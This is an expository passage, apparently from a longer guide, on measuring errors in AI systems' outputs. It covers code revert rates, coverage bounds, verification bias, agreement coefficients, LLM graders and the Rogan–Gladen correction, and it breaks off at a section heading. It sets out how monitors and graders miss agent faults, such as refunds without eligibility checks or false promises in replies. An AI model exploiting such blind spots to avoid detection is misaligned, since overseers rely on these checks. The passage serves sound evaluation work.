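An agent can make a mistake even when the record being checked is correct. If a customer asks it to cancel one of two orders, a check on that order will pass even if the agent cancelled both. To catch this, the operator has to compare everything the agent could have changed, before and after the task. The operator also needs to know the correct final state. Benchmark designers specify it in advance, but in production the operator has to infer it from the customer's request, which may be ambiguous. The database can also be wrong. An order marked "shipped" may still be in the warehouse, and only a later event, such as a delivery scan, would show whether it had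 shipped.

### Code changes that developers undo

Developers who discover that a change was a mistake can revert it, which restores the old code. The revert rate, the share of changes that are reverts, is easy to measure and reflects real use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines it at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the revert rate declined slightly.

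This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature within two weeks. But He and colleagues warn that both measures cover only a short period and miss defects, outages and code that is becoming harder to maintain. A developer may also repair a faulty change with another change instead of reverting it.

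People can revert a fault only if they notice it, and at this company they were looking less closely. The share of changes reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of 224 organizations, reports that by June 2026 human reviewers left only 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had left per thousand lines of all code in early 2024. A flat revert rate could therefore mean that the code is as good as before, or that it is worse and people are catching a smaller share of the faults.

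Growth can also make the revert rate look lower than it is. Suppose developers revert 2% of changes, always a month after making them. If the number of changes rises from 1,000 one month to 2,000 the next, the second month's 20 reverts are only 1% of its changes. At this company, total volume grew by about 9% a month on average, so the same delay would make a true rate of 2% look like 1.8%. An operator can avoid this distortion by following each month's changes for a fixed period, such as 90 days.

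The number of mistakes can also grow while their share of all changes falls. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while total changes per developer rose to 1.8 times theirs.

### What partial coverage allows

To report any of these checks honestly, an operator needs to give its coverage, the share of all outputs it examines, along with its pass rate. For example, if only 40,000 of 100,000 outputs contain citations and 98% of those pass a citation check, the check has a 98% pass rate at 40% coverage.

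| Verification outcome | Outputs | Share of all outputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed | 39,200 | 39.2% |
| Refuted | 800 | 0.8% |
| Not checkable | 60,000 | 60.0% |

The overall failure rate is 0.8% if all the uncheckable outputs are right and 60.8% if they are all wrong. In general, with coverage *c* and a failure rate *f* among the checked outputs, the overall rate lies between *cf* and *cf* + (1 − *c*).

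*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of what can be learned from incomplete data, calls these "worst-case bounds" and traces them to work by Charles Manski in 1989. Unlike a confidence interval, they do not narrow with more data of the same kind. If the operator checked 400,000 outputs out of a million and found the same 98% pass rate, the range would still be 0.8% to 60.8%. Raising the pass rate to 99.9% would lower the upper bound only to 60.04%, while raising coverage to 90%, with the pass rate still at 98%, would lower it to 11.8%.

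The data can't confirm that the uncheckable outputs fail 2% of the time, like the others, but a different check might. Suppose specialists read a random 1,000 of the uncheckable outputs and find 900 right and 20 wrong, but can't decide on the other 80. Apart from sampling error, the failure rate among uncheckable outputs is then between 2% and 10%, and the overall rate is between 2.0% and 6.8%.

All these bounds assume the check's verdicts are correct. If some of the 39,200 passes are mistaken, as often happens with code tests, even the lower bound is too low.

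### When reviewers check only what looks suspicious

Operators tend to check suspicious outputs first, which distorts estimates of how well a monitor works. In the stratified sample described earlier, reviewers found 189 errors among 500 flagged outputs and two among 500 unflagged ones. If they pooled the results, the monitor would seem to have caught 189 of 191 errors, a recall of 99%, when its true recall is 60%. Its specificity would seem to be 62% instead of 99%.

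Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. It arises when doctors do a biopsy mainly on patients whose screening test was abnormal. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983, and it amounts to the inverse-probability weighting described earlier:

recall = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Here *F* is the number of flagged outputs times the error rate among those checked, and *M* is the same product for unflagged outputs. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 had a biopsy and 50 of those had cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 had a biopsy and five of those had cancer. Among biopsied patients only, the recall is 50/55, or 91%. After correction, *F* is about 67 and *M* is 50, so the recall is 57%.

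*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that precision needs no such correction if the flag alone determines which outputs get checked. An operator who reviews only flagged outputs can therefore trust the precision figure.

The correction allows the chance of a check to depend on the test result, but assumes that it does not depend directly on whether the condition is present (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022, *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*). Checks prompted by user complaints break this assumption. Suppose reviewers check 500 unflagged outputs because users complained, and find errors in 50. Applying that 10% rate to all 98,410 unflagged outputs would give an estimate of 9,841 missed errors instead of 400, and a recall of 6%. Day and colleagues recommend checking negatives at random, as in the earlier audit of unflagged outputs.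 Complaints can then form a separate group.

Even with a random audit, finding one more or one fewer missed error can change the corrected figure substantially. Cronin and Vickers cite a cervical cancer study of 435 women that reported a corrected recall of 100% because it had found no missed cases. Finding one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

### How much a person must still inspect

Verification burden is the share of a system's output that a person must inspect to keep the remaining errors below a chosen limit. In July 2026, Ahuja measured it for four models on six document tasks common in regulated financial firms, such as extracting terms from fund documents and reconciling accounts. The tests were run in a laboratory rather than at firms, and four of the six tasks used computer-generated documents that were cleaner than real ones.

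The limit was one error in 100 items. Reviewers would inspect the items with the lowest stated confidence first and skip those above a threshold. Ahuja set the threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half, since an operator can't know in advance which new outputs are wrong.

| Version of the tool | Accuracy | Burden, threshold set in advance | Burden, threshold set with hindsight | Tests within the error limit |
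|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 37.5% | 20 of 20 |
| Cites sources and states confidence | 94.8% | 48.8% | 40.0% | 17 of 20 |
| Also rechecks its own work | 94.8% | 43.5% | 47.0% | 16 of 20 |

The plain tool was slightly more accurate, but people would have to inspect every output because it didn't indicate which were doubtful. Asking for sources and confidence roughly halved the number to inspect. For 100,000 outputs, that would still leave about 49,000, or more than 1,600 hours of work at two minutes each.

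Rechecking saved a little more inspection but made the tool take almost twice as long as the version that only cited sources and stated confidence. The version without rechecking also exceeded the error limit in three of 20 tests, so the counts don't support Ahuja's claim that only the rechecking version did.

The savings depend on whether the tool reports lower confidence when it is wrong. A standard measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For summaries of real filings, the average was 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A reviewer who skipped the most confident half of those summaries would miss nearly half of the errors.

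## Agreement rates and how they are calculated

Operators usually compare verdicts when no test, source or later event can establish whether an output is right. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two sources of verdicts give the same answer. It is simple to calculate but easy to misread, partly because "agreement" can refer to several different comparisons.

### What the rate can compare

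| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| AI system and human expert | How often does the system decide as the expert would? |
| Monitor and human reviewer | Does the monitor flag the outputs that a reviewer would flag? |
| Two human reviewers | Do people apply the definition of an error in the same way? |
| Two models | Does the verdict depend on which model gives it? |
| The same system on repeated runs | How stable are the system's answers? |

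(Some companies also count a user's acceptance of an output as agreement, though the user may not have checked it.)

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) makes several of these comparisons for a single task, in which an AI agent has to decide whether to go ahead with an action, such as deleting a file, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Depending on the model, the ten models tested chose the same response as most of the three human annotators in 50.6% to 73.4% of scenarios. Each model also responded to every scenario five times, and all five answers matched in 52.6% to 93.6% of scenarios. The second range measures only stability, since a model can give the same wrong answer five times.

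An agreement score that combines several comparisons can hide how well a model agrees with a human. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) calculates a joint score for four sets of decisions about which papers to include in a review, one from a human and three from repeated passes of the same model. Three of the six possible pairs therefore compare the model with itself, so a consistent model could raise the score even if it often disagreed with the human. The study also compares the human with each pass separately, which avoids this problem.

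### The formulas

Every measure below uses four counts. For a monitor and a set of reference labels, *a* is the number of outputs that both mark as errors, *b* the number that only the monitor marks, *c* the number that only the reference labels mark, and *d* the number that neither marks. The total is *n*. In the running example, *a* = 600, *b* = 990, *c* = 400, *d* = 98,010 and *n* = 100,000.

Raw agreement = (*a* + *d*) / *n* = 98,610 / 100,000 = 98.6%

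Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects this figure for chance agreement. Chance agreement is how often the two sources would agree if their verdicts were unrelated but each still marked the same share of outputs. The monitor flags 1.59% of outputs and the reference labels mark 1%, so by chance both would mark 0.0159 × 0.01 of outputs and both would pass 0.9841 × 0.99 of them. The expected agreement is the sum of the two, 0.9744.

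Kappa = (raw agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.9861 − 0.9744) / (1 − 0.9744) = 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than unrelated verdicts would produce.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposes a coefficient called AC1, which has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. The estimate is 2*m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average of the two marking rates. Here *m* is 0.01295, so the estimated chance agreement is 0.0256.

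AC1 = (0.9861 − 0.0256) / (1 − 0.0256) = 0.99

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from how much reviewers disagree. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) describes it as a way to judge how far data from two or more observers or measuring instruments can be trusted. Unlike the basic form of kappa, it works with more than two reviewers and allows for outputs that some of them skipped.

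Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is 1,390 / 100,000, or 0.0139. The expected disagreement is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from all 200,000 would differ, which is 0.0256. Alpha is therefore 0.46, almost the same as kappa. Alpha and kappa are usually close when there are only two sources and their marking rates are similar.

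AC1 and alpha give very different results because they use the number 0.0256 differently. Alpha divides the observed disagreement of 0.0139 by 0.0256 and subtracts the result from 1. AC1 can be written the same way, but it divides by 1 − 0.0256, or 0.9744. The same 1,390 disagreements therefore lower alpha much more than AC1.

It is also possible to calculate agreement separately for marked and unmarked outputs. de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, recommend these two formulas:

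Positive agreement = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) = 1,200 / 2,590 = 46%

Negative agreement = 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*) = 196,020 / 197,410 = 99.3%

Positive agreement is the same as the F1 score used in machine learning, which combines precision and recall. An operator can also calculate agreement separately for the outputs the monitor flagged and those it didn't. The reference labels match the monitor's verdict on 38% of flagged outputs, which is the monitor's precision, and on 99.6% of unflagged ones.

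### A monitor that never flags anything

Applying any agreement measure to a monitor that ignores the content of the outputs is a useful check on the measure. The table compares the monitor in the example with one that flags 1.59% of outputs at random and one that flags none.

| Measure | Example monitor | Random flags | No flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall | 60% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Raw agreement | 98.6% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
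| Kappa | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpha | 0.46 | about 0 | about 0 |
| AC1 | 0.986 | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| Positive agreement | 46% | 1% | 0% |
| Negative agreement | 99.3% | 98.7% | 99.5% |

The monitor that never flags anything scores highest on raw agreement, AC1 and negative agreement, although it misses every error. Both useless monitors score at or near zero on kappa, alpha and positive agreement.

Human reviewers can also have a high agreement rate without agreeing on any instance of a rare category. Artstein describes a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, of which about 200 belong to a rare category. If two annotators each marked 200 items and had none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text. Kappa would be slightly below zero, and AC1 would be 0.98.

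*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) studies AI harms described on social media. Two annotators checked samples of an automated system's work and judged most items correct. In some samples, one annotator gave every item the same verdict, and kappa was exactly zero. The paper attributes its low kappas to the lopsided data and treats high raw agreement and AC1 as signs of strong reliability. The annotators may well have been reliable, but giving every item the same verdict does not show that an annotator can spot errors.

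### The prevalence paradox

Kappa can be low even when two reviewers agree on nearly everything, if one verdict is much more common than the other. This is usually called the prevalence paradox. Two reviewers who both pass almost every output will agree most of the time by chance, which leaves little room for them to agree more often than chance predicts.

De Vet and colleagues show that kappa can differ even when the agreement rate is the same. They give two versions of an example in which two rheumatologists judge whether joint damage has progressed in 46 pairs of X-rays. The rheumatologists agree on 38 pairs, or 83%, in both versions, but kappa is 0.45 when they see progression in about 80% of the pairs and 0.63 when they see it in 37%.

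The effect is large when errors are rare. In the next table, the example monitor's recall stays at 60% and its specificity at 99%, and only the prevalence of errors changes.

| Prevalence | Precision | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 6% | 99.0% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 38% | 98.6% | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 87% | 95.1% | 0.68 | 0.94 |

If the system's error rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, an unchanged monitor's kappa would drop from 0.46 to 0.10. An operator who watches only kappa might wrongly conclude that the monitor had broken. AC1 has the opposite problem, since it is highest where false alarms make up 94% of the flags.

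Kappa also has the odd property that it can rise when reviewers disagree more about how common errors are. Suppose two reviewers agree on 70 of 100 outputs. If each flags 80 outputs, kappa is 0.06. If one flags 80 and the other flags only 50, kappa is 0.40, because their different rates lower the agreement expected by chance.

### The dispute over kappa and AC1

Cicchetti and Feinstein described these paradoxes in 1990 and proposed reporting positive and negative agreement separately to address them. De Vet and colleagues also favour this approach, whereas Gwet wanted a single coefficient with a better correction for chance.

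Gwet argues that reviewers agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they guess on only some items. Kappa instead calculates expected agreement as if every verdict were unrelated to the other reviewer's. In Gwet's model, a reviewer who doesn't know the answer picks one of the two verdicts at random, so half of the guesses produce agreement. Guesses can't be identified individually, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the verdicts split. There may be a lot of guessing if reviewers mark about half of the items, but there is probably little if they pass nearly everything. The estimated share is 4*m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the share of items marked, averaged over the two reviewers. Half of this estimate is the correction for chance agreement in AC1.

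If two reviewers each know the right answer for 90% of outputs and flip a coin for the other 10%, each is right 95% of the time and they agree on 90.5% of outputs, however common errors are. Kappa is 0.81 if half of the outputs contain errors but only 0.14 if 1% do. Gwet's target is the share of outputs on which both reviewers know the answer, excluding outputs on which they agree by luck, and it is 0.90 in both cases. AC1 is 0.89 at 1% prevalence. On Gwet's account, kappa is badly wrong because the reviewers are equally careful in both cases.

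But at 1% prevalence, when one of these reviewers flags an output, the other flags it only 19% of the time. Their coin flips produce about five false flags for every real error, so an operator could not rely on their flags. Kappa is low for this reason, but AC1 barely reflects the problem.

In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) object more generally that AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, because 2*m*(1 − *m*) is the probability that two unrelated reviewers with the same marking rate would disagree. For a given level of agreement, AC1 therefore rises as one verdict becomes more common. In their example, two reviewers each mark 90% of items and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, while AC1 is 0.76.

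They also reject Gwet's evidence that AC1 is less biased. Gwet defines the "true" agreement using the same guessing model that produced AC1, so AC1 unsurprisingly comes closest to it. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* argues that the guessing model is more realistic than kappa's, but that Gwet's formula for estimating agreement from it is biased.

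Much of the dispute is about what "chance" means. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that chance agreement is derived from an assumption about how people would label items if they had no real basis for agreeing, rather than observed directly. Replacing kappa with AC1 changes that assumption, so the two coefficients measure different things.

For a monitor that looks for rare harmful errors, kappa is safer than AC1 because a monitor that catches nothing can't score well on it. AC1 is more useful for estimating how often reviewers know the answer, provided they behave as Gwet's model assumes. The model also assumes that a reviewer recognizes errors and error-free outputs equally well. The example monitor doesn't, since its recall is 60% and its specificity is 99%.

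Verbal labels obscure how much the choice of coefficient matters. On a popular scale by Landis and Koch, a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* mentions that Landis and Koch acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary. They designed the scale for kappa, but researchers often apply it to AC1. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, one reviewer's agreement with a senior colleague had a kappa of 0.63 and an AC1 of 0.89, so switching from kappa to AC1 would change the label for the same decisions from "substantial" to "almost perfect".

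### Why the full table belongs beside the score

Even a sensible coefficient can hide a difference that matters to the operator. One such difference is between the example monitor and a more cautious one that catches 377 of the 1,000 errors and wrongly flags 251 good outputs.

| | Example monitor | Cautious monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors caught | 600 | 377 |
| Errors missed | 400 | 623 |
| Good outputs flagged | 990 | 251 |
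| Good outputs left alone | 98,010 | 98,749 |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Positive agreement | 46% | 46% |

The cautious monitor misses 223 more harmful errors but raises 739 fewer false alarms. Which monitor is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and neither score shows how many of each kind a monitor makes. The four counts do show this, and readers can calculate any of the coefficients from them. De Vet and colleagues also consider the complete two-by-two table the most informative.

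Some researchers partly address this by reporting the more serious type of error separately. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 to measure agreement between models, but also counts the relevant papers each model wrongly excluded, because two models with similar F1 scores can miss very different numbers of them.

The table should also show how the outputs were chosen. In the stratified sample described earlier, the monitor had flagged half of the 1,000 outputs checked. Calculated directly from those checks, raw agreement is 69%, kappa is 0.37 and AC1 is 0.43. On the full traffic, the same monitor has a raw agreement of 98.6%, a kappa of 0.46 and an AC1 of 0.99. To estimate agreement on the full traffic from such a sample, the operator has to weight the four counts before applying any formula.

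Two results from Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026) show that raw agreement can conceal large differences in kappa. Language models classified conference papers on AI safety and ethics from their titles and abstracts, and a second model from another developer repeated the work on a sample. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether a paper mentioned harm to people, with a kappa of 0.70. They also agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note, but kappa was only 0.46. About 77% of papers met this second criterion, so the models would often have agreed by chance. AC1 for the second question was 0.79.

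A human reviewer then examined 34 cases where the models disagreed about the second test and sided with the study's main model in 29. That suggests the second model caused most of the disagreement. This review couldn't detect cases where both models made the same mistake, because it covered only disagreements.

The full table in *DelegationBench* shows why a measure with high agreement was uninformative. Two reviewers from Pochampally's lab examined 200 actions that AI agents had taken with software tools. They agreed on whether an action was correct in 95.5% of cases, but kappa was 0.173. One reviewer marked 197 actions correct and three uncertain, while the other marked 192 correct and eight incorrect. Both marked the same 191 actions correct, but they did not agree on any incorrect ones. The first reviewer had marked six of the second's eight incorrect actions as correct and two as uncertain.

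The reviewers disagreed about how to judge an agent that did something safer than the proposed action, so Pochampally did not use correctness as a validated measure. AC1 calculated from the same verdicts is 0.95, which would not have revealed the problem.

The same reviewers had a much higher kappa, 0.687, when asked whether the agent's action did materially the same thing as the proposed one. Their raw agreement was only slightly higher, at 97.0%, but kappa rose because they agreed that six actions were not equivalent. Kappa is imprecise with so few cases of the rarer verdict, and its 95% interval ran from 0.45 to 0.87.

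### How human disagreement limits a monitor's score

An agreement score treats one set of verdicts as the standard. If that standard comes from people who disagree with each other, even a perfect monitor can't reach 100%.

Suppose a reviewer supplies the reference labels for the 100,000 outputs. The reviewer catches 90% of the 1,000 errors and wrongly marks 1% of the good outputs, so 1,890 outputs are labeled as errors, of which 900 are real errors and 990 are good outputs. A perfect monitor would flag exactly the 1,000 real errors. Measured against these labels, its recall would appear to be 900 / 1,890, or 48%, and its kappa would be 0.62. A monitor that reproduced the reviewer's labels, including the mistakes, would have a measured recall of 100% and a kappa of 1.

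Two reviewers of this quality who made their mistakes independently would have a kappa of only 0.42 with each other. Under the same assumption, the example monitor's kappa would drop from 0.46 against the truth to 0.30 against one reviewer. An operator who saw only the 0.30 might blame the monitor for errors that were partly the reviewer's, so the kappa between reviewers is a useful comparison.

Experts can disagree substantially about whether an AI agent's analysis is trustworthy. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields examined 40 data analyses by AI agents. Three reviewers judged from a structured summary whether each analysis contained an error serious enough to make the result untrustworthy. The mean AC1 between pairs of reviewers was 0.30. The average reviewer passed 69% of the analyses,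 so this corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 60%. Reviewers who passed 69% at random would agree about 57% of the time.

An AI reviewer matched the majority verdict on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%, with an AC1 of 0.52, which Miao and colleagues call moderate agreement. This is higher than the agreement between individual experts, but the comparison favours the AI because a majority vote averages out some individual reviewers' quirks. The majority passed 31 of the 40 analyses, so a reviewer who approved everything would have matched it on 31, or 78%, with an AC1 of 0.72. With only 40 analyses, the gap between 28 and 31 could be due to chance, but these figures provide little evidence that the AI reviewer can find the analyses that experts would reject.

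More reviewers can reduce random mistakes in the reference labels, but they can't settle a question that reviewers understand differently. The three annotators in *DelegationBench* had an alpha of 0.54 on whether the agent should act and 0.44 on which of the four responses was right. All three agreed on 79 of the 156 scenarios, two of three agreed on 70, and the other seven had no majority. If an operator discards disputed cases, the monitor's score will probably rise, but only because the hardest outputs are gone. It is better to report the disputed cases as a separate group.

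Agreement rates can be useful for comparing systems even when the labels are imperfect. Changing which annotator was the reference moved Claude Sonnet 5's agreement rate by up to 25.3 percentage points, but the ranking of the ten models changed little. An operator could reasonably use such labels to choose between two models, but not to tell customers that the chosen model is right 70% of the time.

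## Language models as graders, and correcting their counts

Many operators use a language model as a grader, prompting it to judge another system's outputs so that they can label more of them than people could. The grader that Dobi and colleagues run at Pinterest labels over a million items a day, at about a twentieth of the cost of human review. Simply counting a grader's flags usually gives the wrong error rate, but operators can correct the count with a sample of human labels.

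### Setting up a grader

A grader needs a definition of the error, a prompt, the material to judge, a format for its answer, and a calibration set of outputs that both people and the grader have labelled. At Pinterest, specialists review the description of each rule, and the policy prompt is about 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The grader receives the prompt with an item's images and text, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level.

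The operator estimates the grader's recall and specificity from the calibration set. Pinterest launches a new measure only if the grader's labels are close enough to those of its specialists. After launch, people label a random part of each day's sample, and the team retests the grader on fresh sets because an update to the underlying model can change the grader's labels.

Changing a grader's prompt can change the kinds of mistakes it makes without changing how many it makes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models grade 600 answers to difficult exam questions, with the correct answers supplied. They tried three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%. But wrong answers marked as correct made up 81% of the mistakes with the shortest prompt, compared with 52% with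 the longest.

At the average accuracy, a grader makes 21 mistakes in 600 judgments. With the short prompt, it would miss about 17 errors and raise about four false alarms, so its error count would be 13 too low. With the long prompt, it would miss about 11 errors and raise about ten false alarms, which nearly cancel out. An operator who switched from the short prompt to the long one would see the measured error rate rise by two percentage points although the system hadn't changed.

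Switching models had an even larger effect than changing the prompt, while changing the reasoning effort made almost no difference. The accuracy figures may be too high, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the graders' own verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the set-ups agreed. A mistake shared by nearly all the set-ups would therefore count as a right answer.

### What the grader receives

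A grader can't detect an error that leaves no sign in its input. Mohammadi (2026) demonstrated this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support desk. Mohammadi took correct runs by a scripted agent and inserted one fault into each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six fault types left the agent's final reply unchanged.

A small grader that received only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type. It flagged the fault-free versions of the same runs just as often, because the text it received was identical, so these rates are not evidence that it detected the faults. When the same model received the full trace and an instruction to check each step, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 fault-free runs.

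Given the full trace, the grader was worse at separating faulty runs from clean ones when asked only about the reply than when told to check each step. Even when told to check each step, it rarely caught a false promise added to the reply. It flagged one of the four invented sentences every time, but the other three only once in 42 cases. Recall means little without specificity, since an even smaller model flagged 99% of all faults but also flagged every fault-free run.

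Mohammadi also warns that 100 clean runs are too few to approve a grader for production. With no false alarms in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, the grader's precision could then be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

When a check runs while the agent is working, the grader should have only the information available at that point. *Counsel* (2026) gives the grader only what the agent had at each step. An operator who grades finished traces can include later events, such as a failed delivery.

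Dividing the work among several graders can also help. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) used separate graders for questions such as whether an agent followed its plan and whether it called its tools correctly. Together they located 86% of 281 errors that people marked in agents' traces. A single general grader located 31%, or 49% when given a description of how the agent was built.

Researchers agree less about the best format for the answer. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that graders' scores were closest to people's on a scale of 0 to 5 and furthest on 0 to 10. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, however, got slightly better results from fine scales such as 0 to 100 than from a seven-point scale. To count errors, the operator needs a yes or no, but allowing "uncertain" is useful too. The treatment of uncertain verdicts can matter a great deal. When *AgentJudgeBench* (2026)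 counted them all as correct, the ranking of graders bore almost no relation to the original, because the graders that answered "uncertain" most often gained most.

### Why the flagged rate is a biased estimate

Suppose the monitor in the running example is a grader. Its 990 false alarms outnumber its 400 missed errors, so it flags 1.59% of outputs when only 1% contain a harmful error.

The grader can also underestimate the error rate. If 10% of outputs contained an error, the same grader would catch 6,000 of the 10,000 errors and raise 900 false alarms, for a flagged rate of 6.9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the true error rate at which the two kinds of mistake cancel out. That rate is the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, here 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.40), or 2.4%. Because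 the grader overestimates below that point and underestimates above it, its raw counts understate large changes. If the true rate fell from 10% to 1%, the flagged rate would fall only from 6.9% to 1.59%.

When errors are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real errors, so Dobi and colleagues adjust their prompts to minimize false alarms while maintaining a minimum recall.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

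Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this bias in 1978, for medical screening tests. It starts from the two sources of flags, real errors and false alarms. If *p* is the true error rate, then:

flagged rate = recall × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives:

flagged rate = *p* × (recall + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

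true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the running example, this gives (0.0159 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0059 / 0.59 = 0.01, which is the correct rate of 1%.

The calculation gives the right answer here because the recall and specificity are exact. In practice, the operator has to estimate them. The next table shows the result for the same flagged rate of 1.59% when one of the estimates is slightly off.

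| Recall used | Specificity used | Corrected error rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 98.0% | −0.71% |
| 60% | 98.5% | 0.15% |
| 60% | 99.0% | 1.00% |
| 60% | 99.5% | 1.83% |
| 50% | 99.0% | 1.20% |
| 70% | 99.0% | 0.86% |

An error of ten percentage points in recall changes the result by a fifth or less, while an error of half a point in specificity nearly doubles it or reduces it almost to zero. The numerator is the flagged rate minus the false-alarm rate, 1.59% − 1%, so a small increase in the false-alarm rate removes most of the difference. A negative result means that the assumed false-alarm rate would have produced more flags than the grader raised.

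A small change in the classifier's specificity has little effect on the corrected rate when errors are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents and found them in 26.1% of the add-ons. Correcting for the classifier's recall of 82.5% and specificity of 94.2% gives 26.5%. If the specificity were half a point lower, the corrected figure would be 26.0%.

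Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about 10% of the flagged rate. In the running example, the false-alarm rate is 63% of the flagged rate, so the correction is necessary.

### Building the interval

A confidence interval for the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in the flagged rate, the recall and the specificity. Lee and colleagues combine them in this approximate formula for the variance, where *f* is the flagged rate, *R* the recall and *S* the specificity:

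variance = [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *p*² × *R*(1 − *R*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)² × *S*(1 − *S*)/*m*₀] / (*R* + *S* − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of outputs the grader judged, *m*₁ the number of real errors in the calibration set and *m*₀ the number of good outputs in it. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. (Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments that improve the interval when there are few labels.)

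With 100,000 graded outputs and a calibration set of 100 errors and 1,000 good outputs, the interval in the running example is zero to about 2.1%. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 96% of the variance, so grading another million outputs would hardly narrow the interval. Labelling 10,000 good outputs instead of 1,000 would narrow it to roughly 0.6% to 1.4%.

### The correction in a study of peer review

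Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) applied the correction in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers. To measure how often two reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism, they had GPT-5.4 decide which of 65,704 pairs of criticisms matched.

This grader was calibrated on 164 pairs that people had labelled. It correctly identified 61 of the 70 matching pairs (a recall of 0.871) and 91 of the 94 non-matching pairs (a specificity of 0.968).

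| Reviewers compared | Raw share of matching pairs | Corrected share | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two people | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0–7.7% |
| A person and an AI model | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

They built the intervals with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on randomly redrawn data. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew 82 papers from the original 82, allowing repeats, and drew new values for recall and specificity from the range the calibration data supported. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. Pairs from one paper tend to resemble each other, and drawing whole papers accounts for this.

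The correction nearly halved the overlap figure for two people but barely changed the figure for two AI models. It uses a specificity estimate based on only three mistakes in 94 pairs. With one more mistake, the corrected figure for two people would have been 2.1%, and with one fewer it would have been 4.6%. There is still strong evidence that AI reviewers repeat each other more than people do, because the intervals for AI pairs and human pairs are far apart. The evidence doesn't show whether an AI model and a person overlap more than two people do.

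The calibration set contained no pairs in which both criticisms came from people, so Kim and colleagues had to assume that the grader was equally accurate on such pairs. The set also contained a high share of difficult non-matches, in which two reviewers criticized the same part of a paper for different reasons. If these non-matches caused most of the false matches, the grader's specificity on the full data was higher than 0.968 and the correction was too large.

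### Prediction-powered inference

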